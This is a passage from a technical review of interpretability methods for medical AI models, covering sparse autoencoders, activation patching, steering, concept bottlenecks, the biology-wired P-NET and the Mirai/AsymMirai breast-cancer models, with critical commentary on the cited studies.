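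These results reduce some of the doubts about FlatASCEND's features, because a direction that predicts liver cancer at several hospitals is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset. The results don't show whether the features depend on the random seed, since the team measured the same frozen features everywhere. Training the autoencoder again could still divide cirrhosis among several features or merge it with something else.

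A reliable association also does not mean that a feature stands for a separate disease process. When Holland and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, other basic characteristics and the most closely related features, only 27% of the associations remained at the original site. A feature for ascites, fluid in the abdomen, lost 54 of its 68 associations, probably because ascites often accompanies cirrhosis and other serious illnesses. The cirrhosis feature kept six of its nine associations with liver disease.

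The feature with the most associations, 96 before adjustment and 52 after, comes from the CT model and has no settled clinical meaning. It often appears in patients who have had their gallbladder removed, but the surgery did not account for its predictions. The team thinks the model may have learned a sign of disease that radiologists have not described. But their autoencoders work only on the model's final output, so they can't show which earlier layers produced the feature or what those layers responded to in the scan.

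## Tracing pathways between layers and testing them by intervention

Finding a feature at one layer does not show what earlier layers built it from or whether later layers use it, so an analyst has to trace a pathway to answer either question. Probes and autoencoders can suggest where to look, but they only measure what the activations contain, which can include information that has no effect on the network's prediction.

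### Information that a prediction ignores

Suppose a model summarises each patient in two numbers, *r*<sub>1</sub> for infection and *r*<sub>2</sub> for being on a surgical ward, and computes the risk of death from −2 + 3*r*<sub>1</sub> + 0*r*<sub>2</sub>. A probe could identify the ward perfectly from *r*<sub>2</sub>, but changing *r*<sub>2</sub> would never change the risk. Health-record foundation models probably contain a lot of information that a particular risk estimate doesn't use, since details such as the ward help to predict many other possible next events.

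In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) asked II-Medical-8B, a language model fine-tuned for medicine, to sort hospital discharge summaries into 17 broad disease categories. It gave the same answer for about 98% of the summaries and got 6.2% right, close to the 5.9% expected from random guessing. But its activations just before the answer separated the categories more clearly than those of any other model in the study.

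A milder case comes from GPT-2 small, a general language model with the same 12 layers and 768-number vectors as CLMBR-T-Base. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, gave it sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Anna". A sparse autoencoder found features that were strongly active for particular names. The model normally scored the right name 3.73 higher than the wrong one on its internal scale, and switching off one of these features cut that gap by about 0.7. With fifteen of them switched off together, the model still scored the right name higher in 98% of the test sentences. The most selective features also tended to have the weakest effects. This is one researcher's preprint on a simple language task, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in clinical models. It does show that a feature can look important,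 and even contribute a little, without being needed.

### Four ways to intervene

To test whether a component matters, researchers change its activation and measure the effect on the output. They often measure the logit, the sum that the risk formula converts to a probability. Many methods compare a "clean" input with a "corrupted" one that lacks the information under study.

In a hypothetical example, two patient records differ only in one troponin result, which is raised in the clean record and normal in the corrupted one. The model gives the clean record a logit of 2.0 (a risk of 88%) and the corrupted record a logit of −1.0 (27%). The raised result switches on two features at layer 3, heart damage (*D*) and kidney trouble (*K*). Both are 1 in the clean record and 0 in the corrupted one, and the logit is −1 + 2.1*D* + 0.9*K*. Of the 2.1 points that the heart-damage feature adds to the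 logit, 1.5 reach the output through a "heart attack" feature at layer 8, and 0.6 reach the output directly.

| Intervention | Change to the heart-damage feature | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation to zero | Clean record: set to 0 | −0.1 |
| Ablation to the mean | Clean record: set to 0.4, the average patient's value | 0.74 |
| Activation patching | Corrupted record: copied from the clean record | 1.1 |
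| Path patching | Corrupted record: copied, but only where layer 8 uses it | 0.5 |
| Steering | Corrupted record: raised by 0.5 | 0.05 |

Ablation removes a component's own information by replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. In the example, the logit falls by 2.1 with zero but by only 1.26 with the average. Zero may also be a value that no real patient produces. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the type of ablation reversed the ranking of methods for finding pathways.

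Activation patching borrows the replacement from the other record in the pair. Researchers usually express the result as the share of the gap between the two records that the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{1.1 - (-1.0)}{2.0 - (-1.0)} = 0.7$$

The heart-damage feature therefore accounts for 70% of the troponin result's effect on the logit. This figure depends on the scale, and the same patch would have a recovery of 0.79 if it were calculated with risks instead of logits. Recovery can also exceed 1 when a component overshoots, or fall below 0 when it works against the others. In GPT-2 small, Munigety found one attention head with a recovery of 1.02 and another whose recovery was clearly negative.

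Patching can also go from the corrupted record into the clean one, and the two directions give different results when a model has a backup feature. Suppose the logit were −1 + 3 × the larger of two features, *A* and *B*, and both were 1 in the clean record and 0 in the corrupted one. Copying the clean *A* into the corrupted record would raise the logit to 2.0, a recovery of 1. Copying the corrupted *A* into the clean record would change nothing, because *B* would still be 1. The first test shows that *A* is sufficient for the prediction, and the second shows that it is not necessary.

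Path patching tests a connection between two components rather than the whole influence of one. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The analyst looks for "sender" components that affect the output, then treats those as "receivers" and looks for earlier components that affect them, repeating this back through the layers. In the example, the route through layer 8 has a recovery of 0.5 and the direct route has 0.2. These add up to the total recovery of 0.7 only because the example is a simple sum.

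The number of possible connections grows quickly with model size. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads in each of its 12 layers, so it has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, before counting the feed-forward blocks. Faster methods therefore estimate each effect by multiplying the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the slope of the output at that point. This works well where the output changes linearly with the activation, but it can miss a backup like *B*.

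Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to test whether the output shifts as the direction's label implies. It does not require a corrupted record. However, adding a large vector can produce activations that no real patient's record would produce, and almost any large vector will change the output. A steering experiment therefore needs to compare the chosen direction with random directions of the same length.

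### Choosing the corrupted record

A medical record is harder to edit than a sentence in the name task, where an analyst can replace one name and still have a normal sentence. An analyst could replace the token for a raised troponin with the token for a normal one, which keeps the number and timing of events the same. But a patient with a raised troponin soon has repeat tests, a heart tracing and probably a blood thinner. If those stay in the record, it contains treatment without a reason for it, and the treatment may keep the predicted risk high. If the analyst changes them too, the experiment tests the whole response to a suspected heart attack rather than the troponin result alone.

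One solution is to end both copies of the record just after the changed event, so that neither contains the later tests and treatment. Deleting the troponin test is less satisfactory, because whether doctors ordered it is itself informative.

Yeo and colleagues tested their intensive-care models by deleting the event, replacing its value with the median among training patients, or replacing it with the same patient's nearest value in time. They chose the last as their main method because they judged it closest to a realistic clinical alternative. It avoids giving a patient in kidney failure one normal kidney result. But if a patient's troponin stayed high for two days, the nearest value would also be high, so the edit would hardly test the model's use of troponin.

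Seth and colleagues regard building these pairs as the practical bottleneck in finding pathways for all but a few standard language tasks. This difficulty may be why so few studies have traced pathways in health-record models.

### Syndromes built from simpler features

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, listed at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes the most direct claim about pathways in a health-record model. According to its abstract, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a transformer built from MIMIC-IV records and used a language model to label the features. Some single features were candidate matches for known clinical syndromes. The researchers report that the model builds these features from lower-level ones in earlier layers, and that activation patching produced measurable effects in pairs of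 source and target features.

If this holds up, it would nearly match the first position's prediction. For a syndrome such as heart failure, a late layer might have a feature that depends on earlier features for breathlessness, diuretics and a raised heart-strain marker. An analyst could then state the pathway and check each step.

The claim is plausible, but readers can't judge its strength from the abstract, which gives no effect sizes, no number of pairs and no comparison with randomly chosen source features. That comparison is important because features in neighbouring layers share a running vector, so changing almost any earlier feature could have a measurable effect on a later one. An effect on a syndrome feature also doesn't establish an effect on a patient's predicted risk, just as being able to read a patient's ward from the model doesn't establish that the ward affects the prediction.

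### Seventeen disease categories in eleven language models

Vaidyanathan and colleagues provide far more detail, but they studied language models that process discharge summaries, not models of coded histories. They tested five Qwen and six Gemma models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on 8,617 summaries from MIMIC-IV. Each summary was labelled with the ICD-9 chapter of its main diagnosis. ICD-9 is an older edition of the International Classification of Diseases, and its chapters are broad groups such as circulatory or respiratory disease. The researchers used half of the summaries to find directions and the other half to test them.

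To build the direction for a chapter *C*, they averaged each summary's activations over all its tokens and used a sparse autoencoder to turn the average into feature scores, *z*. They then subtracted the mean scores of summaries outside the chapter from the mean scores of those inside it, and used the decoder to convert the difference back into a direction in the model's own activations:

$$v_C = W_{dec}\,(\bar{z}_{\text{in } C} - \bar{z}_{\text{outside } C})$$

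In the earlier two-unit example, the feature directions were (1, 0) for pregnancy, (−0.5, 0.87) for prostate cancer and (−0.5, −0.87) for newborn jaundice. Suppose summaries in the pregnancy chapter have mean scores of 0.9, 0 and 0.1 on these features, and other summaries have 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. Subtracting the second set from the first gives 0.8, −0.3 and −0.1. Multiplying each difference by its feature's direction and adding the results gives (1.00, −0.17), which is close to the pregnancy direction but tilted slightly away from prostate cancer.

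One feature per chapter was enough to distinguish the chapters fairly well. At the best layer, each chapter's best feature had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. Logistic probes using all the activations reached 0.90 to 0.93 on ten of the eleven models, which is roughly the best that any method based on a weighted sum can do. On questions written by patients, the Qwen directions kept 45% to 86% of their advantage over guessing.

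The features depended on more than the name of a disease. Of the ten most discriminating features for each chapter in the Qwen models, an average of only 2.0 to 2.7 were active when the text contained just a diagnosis. Fewer than one was active on average for summaries from the neighbouring chapter, and almost none for sentences about geography, sport or food.

The setup has two problems. First, the summaries included the section that states the discharge diagnosis, so sorting them is more like reading a diagnosis than making one. Second, both comparison methods, a probe and a simpler direction, were computed from the trained model's activations, so neither shows how well a simple word count would have done.

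Second, the published list of chapters, which is also part of the prompt, pairs many names with the wrong codes. It assigns codes 390 to 459 to diseases of the sense organs and 460 to 519 to circulatory disease, but in ICD-9, circulatory disease is 390 to 459. The names remain one chapter late through the end of the list, where the injury chapter is missing. A heart attack (code 410) would therefore match "sense organs" by number and "circulatory" by name. The chapter counts also add up to 9,217, not 8,617. These errors may be only in the write-up, but if the models received this list, the "correct" letter was ambiguous for many patients.

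### Steering towards the right answer

To test whether the models use these directions, the team asked each model to choose a chapter by letter and added the correct chapter's direction to the activations at the last token. They tried every layer and a range of strengths, chose the best combination on one half of the summaries, and measured its effect on the other half.

They also designed four controls:

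- **Shuffled labels.** They built directions from arbitrary groups of summaries, to check that the procedure alone didn't create a useful direction.
- **Wrong chapter.** They added the direction of a different chapter.
- **Random direction.** They added a random direction of the same length.
- **Answer letter.** They added the direction that most directly raises the probability of the correct letter, in case the chapter direction was just a disguised version of it.

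The answer-letter direction did not reproduce the effect, and in the most closely examined model it was almost at right angles to the chapter directions. The main results give figures only for the random-direction control. The table shows the change in the probability of the correct letter, in percentage points, for six of the eleven models.

| Model | Probability before | Correct chapter | Random direction | Difference |
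|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.1% | +4.1 | −1.7 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 42.2% | +6.9 | −2.5 | +9.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 9.9% | +0.6 | −3.5 | +4.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 55.3% | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 48.3% | +0.6 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 49.6% | +1.9 | −0.6 | +2.5 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues emphasise that steering had a positive effect on all eleven models. The evidence is good for the Qwen models, which gained 4.1 to 7.8 points, but no Gemma model gained more than 2 points, and the confidence intervals for two of them include zero. Steering hardly helped Gemma-3-4B-pt, and its difference in the last column looks large because the random directions made the model worse. On MedGemma-4B-it, random directions did slightly better than the correct one, which the team attributes to using an autoencoder trained on a different version of the model.

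### Does a readable concept at every layer mean there is a circuit?

The AUC of the best single feature was nearly the same at every depth. A transformer's design would produce this result even without circuits, so it isn't enough to infer, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues do, that each chapter has a consistent, reusable circuit throughout the network.

Each block adds its output to the running vector, so whatever one layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it. If layer 2 adds 1 along the circulatory direction and no later block changes the value along that direction, a probe will find the same value at layer 30, even if no layer in between has used it. The starting point is high because, in the earliest layers, the average over all tokens is still close to an average of the words in the summary, which usually reveal the diagnosis. The best feature at one layer also need not be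 related to the best feature at the next.

The team's steering results weaken the inference further. In Qwen3-8B-Base, steering at the most effective layers changed the probability of the correct letter by 0.283 between the weakest and strongest settings. At other layers where the chapter was just as readable, the change was only 0.022. If readability reflected a circuit in constant use, we would expect a more even effect across layers.

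However, some of that contrast may be an artefact of the intervention's strength. The team used the same absolute strengths at every layer, but the activations grow with depth. In this model, their extent along the chapter directions increased 130-fold from the first layer to the last, so the same intervention is relatively much weaker in a late layer. The layers where it had weak effects were later than those where it had strong effects. In a later experiment, the team scaled the strength to the size of the activations. Repeating the layer comparison with that scaling would show how much of the contrast is real.

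The team suggests that steering works best in the second half of the network because that is where a model turns its internal computation into an answer. The Qwen results fit this explanation, but the Gemma models responded best at layers 2 to 11, which is early in networks that have at least 34 layers according to the paper. However, the autoencoders failed in the late layers of most Gemma models, so those layers were not fully tested.

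Evidence for a circuit would have to show that features in one layer affect features in later layers. An analyst could patch the circulatory feature at layer 10, check whether the circulatory feature at layer 20 changes, and then use path patching to measure how much of the effect on the answer passes through the layer 20 feature. Steering at one layer shows that a direction there can influence the answer, but it doesn't show how that influence reaches the answer.

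### Diagnoses and doctors' preferences

In a more realistic test, three models wrote out a diagnosis for each of 1,624 summaries while the team steered every generated token towards the correct chapter. Steering changed few answers. The two middle columns of the table are calculated from the published totals on the assumption that every changed answer switched between right and wrong, which is consistent with the published p-values.

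| Model | Changed answers | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain per 100 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 74 | 46 | 28 | 1.1 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 136 | 87 | 49 | 2.3 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 118 | 69 | 49 | 1.2 | 0.080 |

Random directions did not help, and steering towards the wrong chapter made the answers worse, so the chapter directions seem to affect free text. The result is less impressive as a way to improve diagnosis, because the experiment supplied the correct chapter and then scored whether the model named a diagnosis in that chapter, which gave the model much of the answer. The team argues that a hospital often knows the relevant department in advance, but such a hospital would probably try prompting first. Telling a model in the prompt that it was a specialist in the right field raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points on the letter task,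 although that is a different task.

The team also tested whether doctors prefer answers written while the relevant direction was more active. A senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student compared pairs of Qwen3.5-27B's answers to questions about bones, joints and muscles, without knowing how the model had produced them. The team predicted beforehand that the raters would prefer the answer with the higher average activation.

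Leaving out ties, the prediction was right in 55.7% of 194 judgments, which is compatible with chance (p = 0.13). It was right in 66% of the half with the larger differences in activation and 76% of the quarter with the largest, which implies about 45% for the half with the smaller differences. This trend would be expected if the direction mattered, but the planned analysis listed breakdowns by type of comparison and by model, not by the size of the difference. The two raters also judged the same 38 cases, so the judgments are not independent and the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. Even a firm correlation wouldn't show that the activation made an answer better, since staying on the subject might both please a doctor and activate the direction.

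### Steering a chest X-ray model

A test that scores only the intended effect of steering can miss unintended damage to the output. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* measured both intended and unintended changes in MAIRA-2, which writes reports on chest X-rays. The researchers chose features whose labels had predicted their activity well, all from layer 15 of MAIRA-2's 32-layer language model. They added one feature's direction at a time to every token and compared the new report with the original for 7,906 X-ray studies. A language model judged whether each report had changed in the intended way, in other ways, or both.

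Steering rarely produced only the change described by the feature's label. Even for the most successful feature, 11.3% of reports had the intended change and no other. Across all features, about 35% of reports did not change. For some features, more than half of the reports had unrelated changes and almost none had the intended one.

Steering with a feature for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) changed a report of no effusion to one of a small effusion on the left. It also changed the explanation for a hazy patch from a possible infection to a probable partial collapse of the lung, a side effect that is at least medically related. Steering worked less well with a feature labelled as notifying doctors of findings by telephone, adding a collapsed lung to one report but no mention of a telephone call.

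The scores probably understate success in some cases. If a report already mentions fluid on both sides, an effusion feature should leave it unchanged, but the judge would record this as no change rather than a success. Vague reports also tended to become more specific, which counted as an unrelated change. But neither problem explains an invented collapsed lung. The researchers suggest that the features may mix several concepts, or that adding the same amount to every token is too crude. A feature's label was a poor guide to its effect on the report, even though the researchers had picked features with reliable labels.

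### Where medical training changes a model

Researchers can also intervene on the parameters. If medical training altered one identifiable part of a network, that part would be a natural place to look for clinical pathways. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) tested whether this happens in two pairs of language models, each a general model and a medical version made from it: Gemma-3-4B-IT with MedGemma-4B-IT, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with HuatuoGPT-o1-7B.

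The researchers subtracted the general model's weights from the medical model's and called the difference the update. They then added all or part of the update to the general model and measured how much of the medical model's advantage this recovered on 1,810 multiple-choice medical questions. The score works like recovery in activation patching, where 0 means no gain over the general model and 1 means the medical model's full gain.

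| | MedGemma-4B-IT | HuatuoGPT-o1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over the general model, in percentage points | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Score with the whole update to the text layers | 0.974 | 1.183 |
| Score with the feed-forward changes only | 0.699 | 1.024 |
| Score with random parts of the update, same number of parameters | 0.814 | 1.115 |
| Score with random parts of the update, same overall size of change | 0.563 | 1.098 |

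The whole update reproduced the gain in both pairs. The feed-forward changes alone also did well, but random parts of the update with the same number of parameters did better in both pairs. The feed-forward blocks hold most of the parameters, 87% of the ones tested in the Qwen pair. Their changes may therefore have done well more because they include so much of the update than because of where they are, so this result doesn't show that medical knowledge sits in those blocks.

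Removing changes from the full update also gave mixed results. Without the feed-forward changes, the score fell to 0.359 for MedGemma and 0.293 for HuatuoGPT. Without the attention changes, it fell to 0.699 and 0.756, respectively. The update to the text layers consists only of attention and feed-forward changes, so removing the attention changes should give the same score as applying the feed-forward changes alone. The two scores agree for MedGemma, but for HuatuoGPT they are 0.756 and 1.024. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the MedGemma results are safer to rely on.

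The researchers conclude that the gain comes from the update as a whole and that no broad type of component uniquely explains it. They don't claim to have found or ruled out any circuit. The smallest unit they tested was a whole weight matrix, and this kind of test could miss a pathway for one disease that involves a few directions in several matrices.

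## The case for building clinical functions into the model

A sparse autoencoder may return different features when trained with a different random seed, and steering one feature may change parts of a report unrelated to that feature's label. Some researchers conclude that there was never good reason to expect a model's components to have distinct clinical functions. Ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions, so nothing keeps one clinical idea in one part of the network. On this view, a component has a dependable function only if the model's designers built it in.

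Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for this position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An explanation produced after training is in effect a second model. If it matched the original for every patient, a hospital could use it instead. If it matches for only 90% of patients, it is wrong about one in ten, and the doctor can't tell which ones. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin therefore wants developers to use models that people can follow directly.

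Her argument is strongest against explanations that claim to cover a whole model. A claim that one direction represents raised troponin can be true and useful even if most of the model is undescribed. But a doctor who relied on that claim would still want to know what the rest of the model contributes. In FlatASCEND, the sparse features missed 10% to 15% of the variation in layer 6 activations.

Developers have tried to fix a component's meaning in advance by making the prediction pass through named concepts, copying the network's connections from known biology, or replacing the later layers with a simple calculation.

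### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer that developers train to carry named concepts, such as fever or anaemia, and through which every prediction has to pass. In its plain form it has two steps:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma(W_c\,p + b_c), \qquad \hat{\ell} = W_d\,\hat{c} + b_d$$

Here *p* is the network's summary of the patient. The first step turns *p* into a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, using the same S-shaped function (σ) as the risk formula for CLMBR-T-Base. The second step computes the logit of each diagnosis as a weighted sum of the concept scores. During training, developers compare the concept scores with concept labels and the predictions with the true diagnoses.

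Suppose the logit for heart failure is −3 + 2.5 × (swollen legs) + 2 × (raised BNP), where BNP is a blood marker of heart strain. With concept scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the logit is 0.85, a probability of 70%. A doctor who knows the BNP was normal can set that score to 0, which lowers the probability to 32%. Correcting a probe's output wouldn't change the prediction, because the network doesn't use that output to make it.

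*SHIFAMIND* (Sved and Lu, 2026) compared a plain bottleneck with a new design, ShifaMind. Both are clinical language models that assign 50 common diagnosis codes to discharge summaries, using 113,918 admissions from MIMIC-IV. Each summarises the text in 768 numbers and has 160 concepts.

| Model | Average AUC over the 50 codes |
|---|---|
| LAAT, an established coding model without concepts | 0.947 |
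| ShifaMind | 0.942 |
| ShifaMind without its concept queries | 0.936 |
| Plain concept bottleneck | 0.699 |

The plain bottleneck did terribly, and its training seems to have gone wrong. Sved and Lu instead attribute the result to squeezing 768 numbers into 160 scores, which they say limits what the model can represent and weakens the training signal. But limited capacity is probably not the main problem. The 160 concepts include diabetes, gout, asthma and COPD, which are almost the names of some of the codes, so accurate scores for them should predict those codes well. Sved and Lu trained the plain version only once, with the same optimiser and loss as ShifaMind, so 0.699 is weak evidence of how much using named concepts hurts performance in general.

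The concept labels are also rough. A rule marks a concept as present when its keyword appears in the summary without a negation such as "denies". One of the keywords is "troponin", so a summary that reports a normal troponin would probably count as positive.

### Information that gets around the concepts

ShifaMind regains the lost accuracy by letting much more through. It has 160 queries, one for each concept, which use attention to collect information from the text. The model averages the results into a single vector of 768 numbers, *p<sub>c</sub>*. It then computes a gate, *g*, from this vector and from its summary of the whole text, and multiplies the two entry by entry:

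$$z = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(g \odot p_c), \qquad \hat{\ell} = W_d\,z + b_d$$

LayerNorm rescales values, and each entry of the gate lies between 0 and 1. The concept scores that clinicians see come from a separate branch, which the diagnosis does not use. If the heart-failure example ran on ShifaMind, a doctor who corrected the BNP score would change the number on the screen but not the diagnosis.

Sved and Lu argue that the diagnosis still depends on the concepts, because the summary of the whole text can reach the diagnosis only through the gate. They point out that if *p<sub>c</sub>* were zero, every patient would get the same logits. But if *p<sub>c</sub>* were the same non-zero vector for every patient, it would carry no information about any of them, yet the gate would still vary from patient to patient, and the diagnoses could vary with it. The training also rewards *p<sub>c</sub>* for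 resembling the summary of the whole text. Replacing *p<sub>c</sub>* with that summary, which removes the concept queries, lowered the AUC by only 0.006.

Sved and Lu also tested the model by hiding the words for the five concepts most closely correlated with a diagnosis. The predicted probability of that diagnosis fell by 0.134 on average, compared with 0.020 for the patient's other diagnoses. The larger drop confirms that the model responds to relevant words, as any good coding model should. The test can't show that the information travels through the matching queries, and Sved and Lu don't claim that each query detects the concept it started from.

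Even a plain bottleneck can carry information that its labels don't describe, which is called concept leakage. Suppose a bottleneck for predicting death includes the concept "on a ventilator". Training could give ventilated patients a score of 0.99 if their notes mention comfort care and 0.90 if they don't. If the final layer gives this concept a weight of 50, the difference of 0.09 adds 4.5 to the logit, enough to raise a predicted risk from 10% to 91%. The concept would still pass an accuracy check with a cut-off of 0.5, because both scores correctly count as "yes".

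Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would stop them from carrying extra information in this way, but it would also hide real uncertainty about the concept. Another remedy from earlier research is to add a separate channel for information outside the concepts. This makes the concept scores less likely to carry extra information, but part of every prediction then comes from information that has no clinical name.

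### A network wired by biology

Developers can also name a layer's components by restricting what each one connects to, instead of training the layer to match labels. *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes P-NET, a network built this way that uses a tumour's DNA to distinguish primary prostate cancers from metastatic ones that resist hormone treatment. P-NET is small by the standards of foundation models, with far fewer parameters than the 14 million in a fully connected version with the same layers and units.

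P-NET has three inputs for each gene, which record mutations, extra copies and lost copies. If a tumour has extra copies of the gene MDM4, one of that gene's inputs records them. MDM4's three inputs feed only the MDM4 node, which connects only to the biological pathways in which a curated database lists the gene. Some of these pathways involve p53, a protein that suppresses tumours and that MDM4 can block. The pathways connect to broader biological processes, again only where the database records a link, and the signal eventually reaches the prediction. The network covers about 3,000 biological pathways.

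On held-out patients from a set of 1,013, P-NET had an AUC of 0.93. In two outside groups it correctly classified 73% of the primary tumours and 80% of the metastatic ones. The team measured each node's importance with DeepLIFT, which passes credit for a prediction backwards through the network. The gene MDM4 scored unexpectedly high, so they tested it in the laboratory. Disabling it slowed the growth of prostate cancer cells, and a drug that inhibits MDM4 worked better on cells with a normal TP53 gene.

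These experiments are good evidence about prostate cancer but weaker evidence about P-NET. Extra copies of MDM4 were more common in the resistant tumours, so simply comparing how often each gene was altered might have drawn attention to it too.

The wiring determines which genes can influence a node, but it doesn't fix what the node computes from them. Training adjusts the weights only to separate the two kinds of tumour, so a node called "cell cycle checkpoints" may compute any combination of its genes that helps separate them. A reader can learn from the name where the node's information comes from, but can't infer the node's function.

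### Retraining P-NET

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, checked whether P-NET's importance scores are stable and whether they reflect the patients' data. They trained about 50 networks in each of three experiments.

| Experiment | AUC | Importance scores |
|---|---|---|
| Real data, new random starting weights | Similar to the original | Close to the original for many nodes, clearly different for others |
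| Artificial data in which every input predicts the outcome perfectly | Near 1 | Consistent differences between nodes; correlation with real scores 0.25 |
| Real inputs, shuffled outcomes | Near 0.5 | Consistent differences between nodes; correlation with real scores 0.48 |

In the first experiment, the most important node in each of the last two layers of the published network ranked second in the retrained networks. This problem is milder than the one with FlatASCEND's autoencoders, where most features did not have a close match in every run. P-NET's nodes keep the same names, so an analyst can average their scores over many runs.

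The experiment with shuffled outcomes is more damaging. Shuffling leaves no real relationship between the data and the outcomes for the network to learn, yet the same nodes kept getting high scores, and these were often the nodes that score highly on real data. Nodes that receive information from many others tend to score highly whatever the data.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny suggest subtracting the shuffled scores from the real ones. After this correction, MDM4 still stands out, as does AR, the gene for the androgen receptor. TP53 falls below zero, so its high score in P-NET could come from its position in the network alone, though the gene may still matter in prostate cancer. They also trained P-NET on four cancers. The raw scores for different cancers had correlations of 0.55 to 0.83, which suggests that much of the apparent biology reflected the network's wiring, which was the same each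 time. The correction reduced the correlations to between −0.02 and 0.47. They also reviewed 25 models of this type and found that developers had trained only one repeatedly and compared only one with shuffled outcomes.

All of these experiments kept P-NET's connections as they were. Another test would be to reconnect the genes to biological pathways at random, keeping the number of connections per node, and train the network again. If the randomised network predicted equally well, P-NET's accuracy would owe more to the small number of connections than to their biological accuracy. Elmarakeby and colleagues compared P-NET with fully connected networks, but that comparison cannot separate these two explanations.

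### From Mirai to AsymMirai

A third approach starts with a successful black box and replaces its least readable part. Mirai predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer in each of the next five years from a routine screening mammogram. The review *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis and prognosis* lists its four stages. An image encoder turns each of the four X-rays, two views of each breast, into a set of features. A transformer, called the aggregator, combines the features. The third stage estimates the woman's clinical risk factors, and the fourth adds up the risks over successive years, so the five-year risk is never lower than the one-year risk. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a study in which researchers used Mirai's scores to select women for a faster screening process,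 but not to guide the reading of their images.

Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, including Rudin, suspected that Mirai relies on differences between the left and right breast (*AsymMirai*, 2024). Some datasets had images of only one breast, so the team had supplied the other by mirroring, and Mirai rated all of these women as low risk. When the team then mirrored one breast in complete examinations, Mirai again predicted low risk, even for women with lesions that needed attention. Some difference between the breasts therefore seems necessary for a high score, but the test doesn't show that it is sufficient.

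AsymMirai keeps Mirai's image encoder and discards the transformer. For each view, it measures how much the features of the two breasts differ at every location, finds the window with the largest difference, and averages the results for the two views:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\max_w d_{\text{top}}(w) + \max_w d_{\text{side}}(w)\right)$$

Here *d*(*w*) is the difference inside window *w*, for the view from above and the angled side view. If the largest differences in the two views were 0.7 and 0.5, the score would be 0.6. The program uses the same score for all five years and can draw the chosen window on the mammogram as a red box.

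| Years ahead | AUC, AsymMirai | AUC, Mirai | Correlation between their scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

AsymMirai keeps 76% to 85% of Mirai's advantage over guessing, depending on the year, which is impressive for such a simple rule. Donnelly and colleagues note that the confidence intervals overlap, but both models scored the same women, and the direct comparison shows a clear difference in every year (p = 0.002 or less). The comparison also slightly favored AsymMirai, because the team trained it on other patients from the same dataset, while Mirai's developers trained their model on data from elsewhere.

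### Does AsymMirai explain Mirai?

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that left-right difference is a key to Mirai's predictions. The mirrored images support this better than the similar AUCs do, because two models can rank patients about equally well for different reasons. A correlation of 0.70 means that a linear relationship with AsymMirai's score accounts for only about half of the variation in Mirai's (0.70² = 0.49). The team acknowledges that it can't explain Mirai's prediction when the two models disagree.

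AsymMirai and Mirai disagreed about a 60-year-old woman who had implants in both breasts, but whose implant was missing from one of the images. AsymMirai gave her a moderate risk of cancer because of the mismatch. Mirai put her in the 20th percentile of risk, and she did not develop cancer. Mirai must have used something that AsymMirai lacks. An analyst could test Mirai more directly by copying the encoder's features for one small region from one breast to the other and checking whether Mirai's predicted risk falls.

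AsymMirai is still easier to check than its parent model, Mirai, regardless of how much it reveals about Mirai. A radiologist who sees the red box on a badly positioned breast can disregard the score. Radiologists can also compare the box's position across screenings. In 549 women it stayed in nearly the same place from one screening to the next, and among the 183 of them with enough follow-up, the three-year AUC was 0.92. However, only five of the 549 developed cancer, so the AUC depends on at most five cases.

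The box shows where the breasts differ but not how, because AsymMirai compares unnamed features learned by Mirai's encoder. Other researchers have tried to name these features by clustering Mirai's image patches. *Mammo-FM* (Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the encoder in both Mirai and AsymMirai with one trained on mammograms together with their reports. The resulting system can highlight the sentences in a report that match the image regions behind a prediction.

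Reusing the encoder also carries over its faults. AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.73 for white women and 0.63 for African American women, and Mirai had a similar gap (0.77 and 0.69). Donnelly and colleagues attribute the gap to Mirai's training data, which included few African American patients.

### A test for a fully explained model

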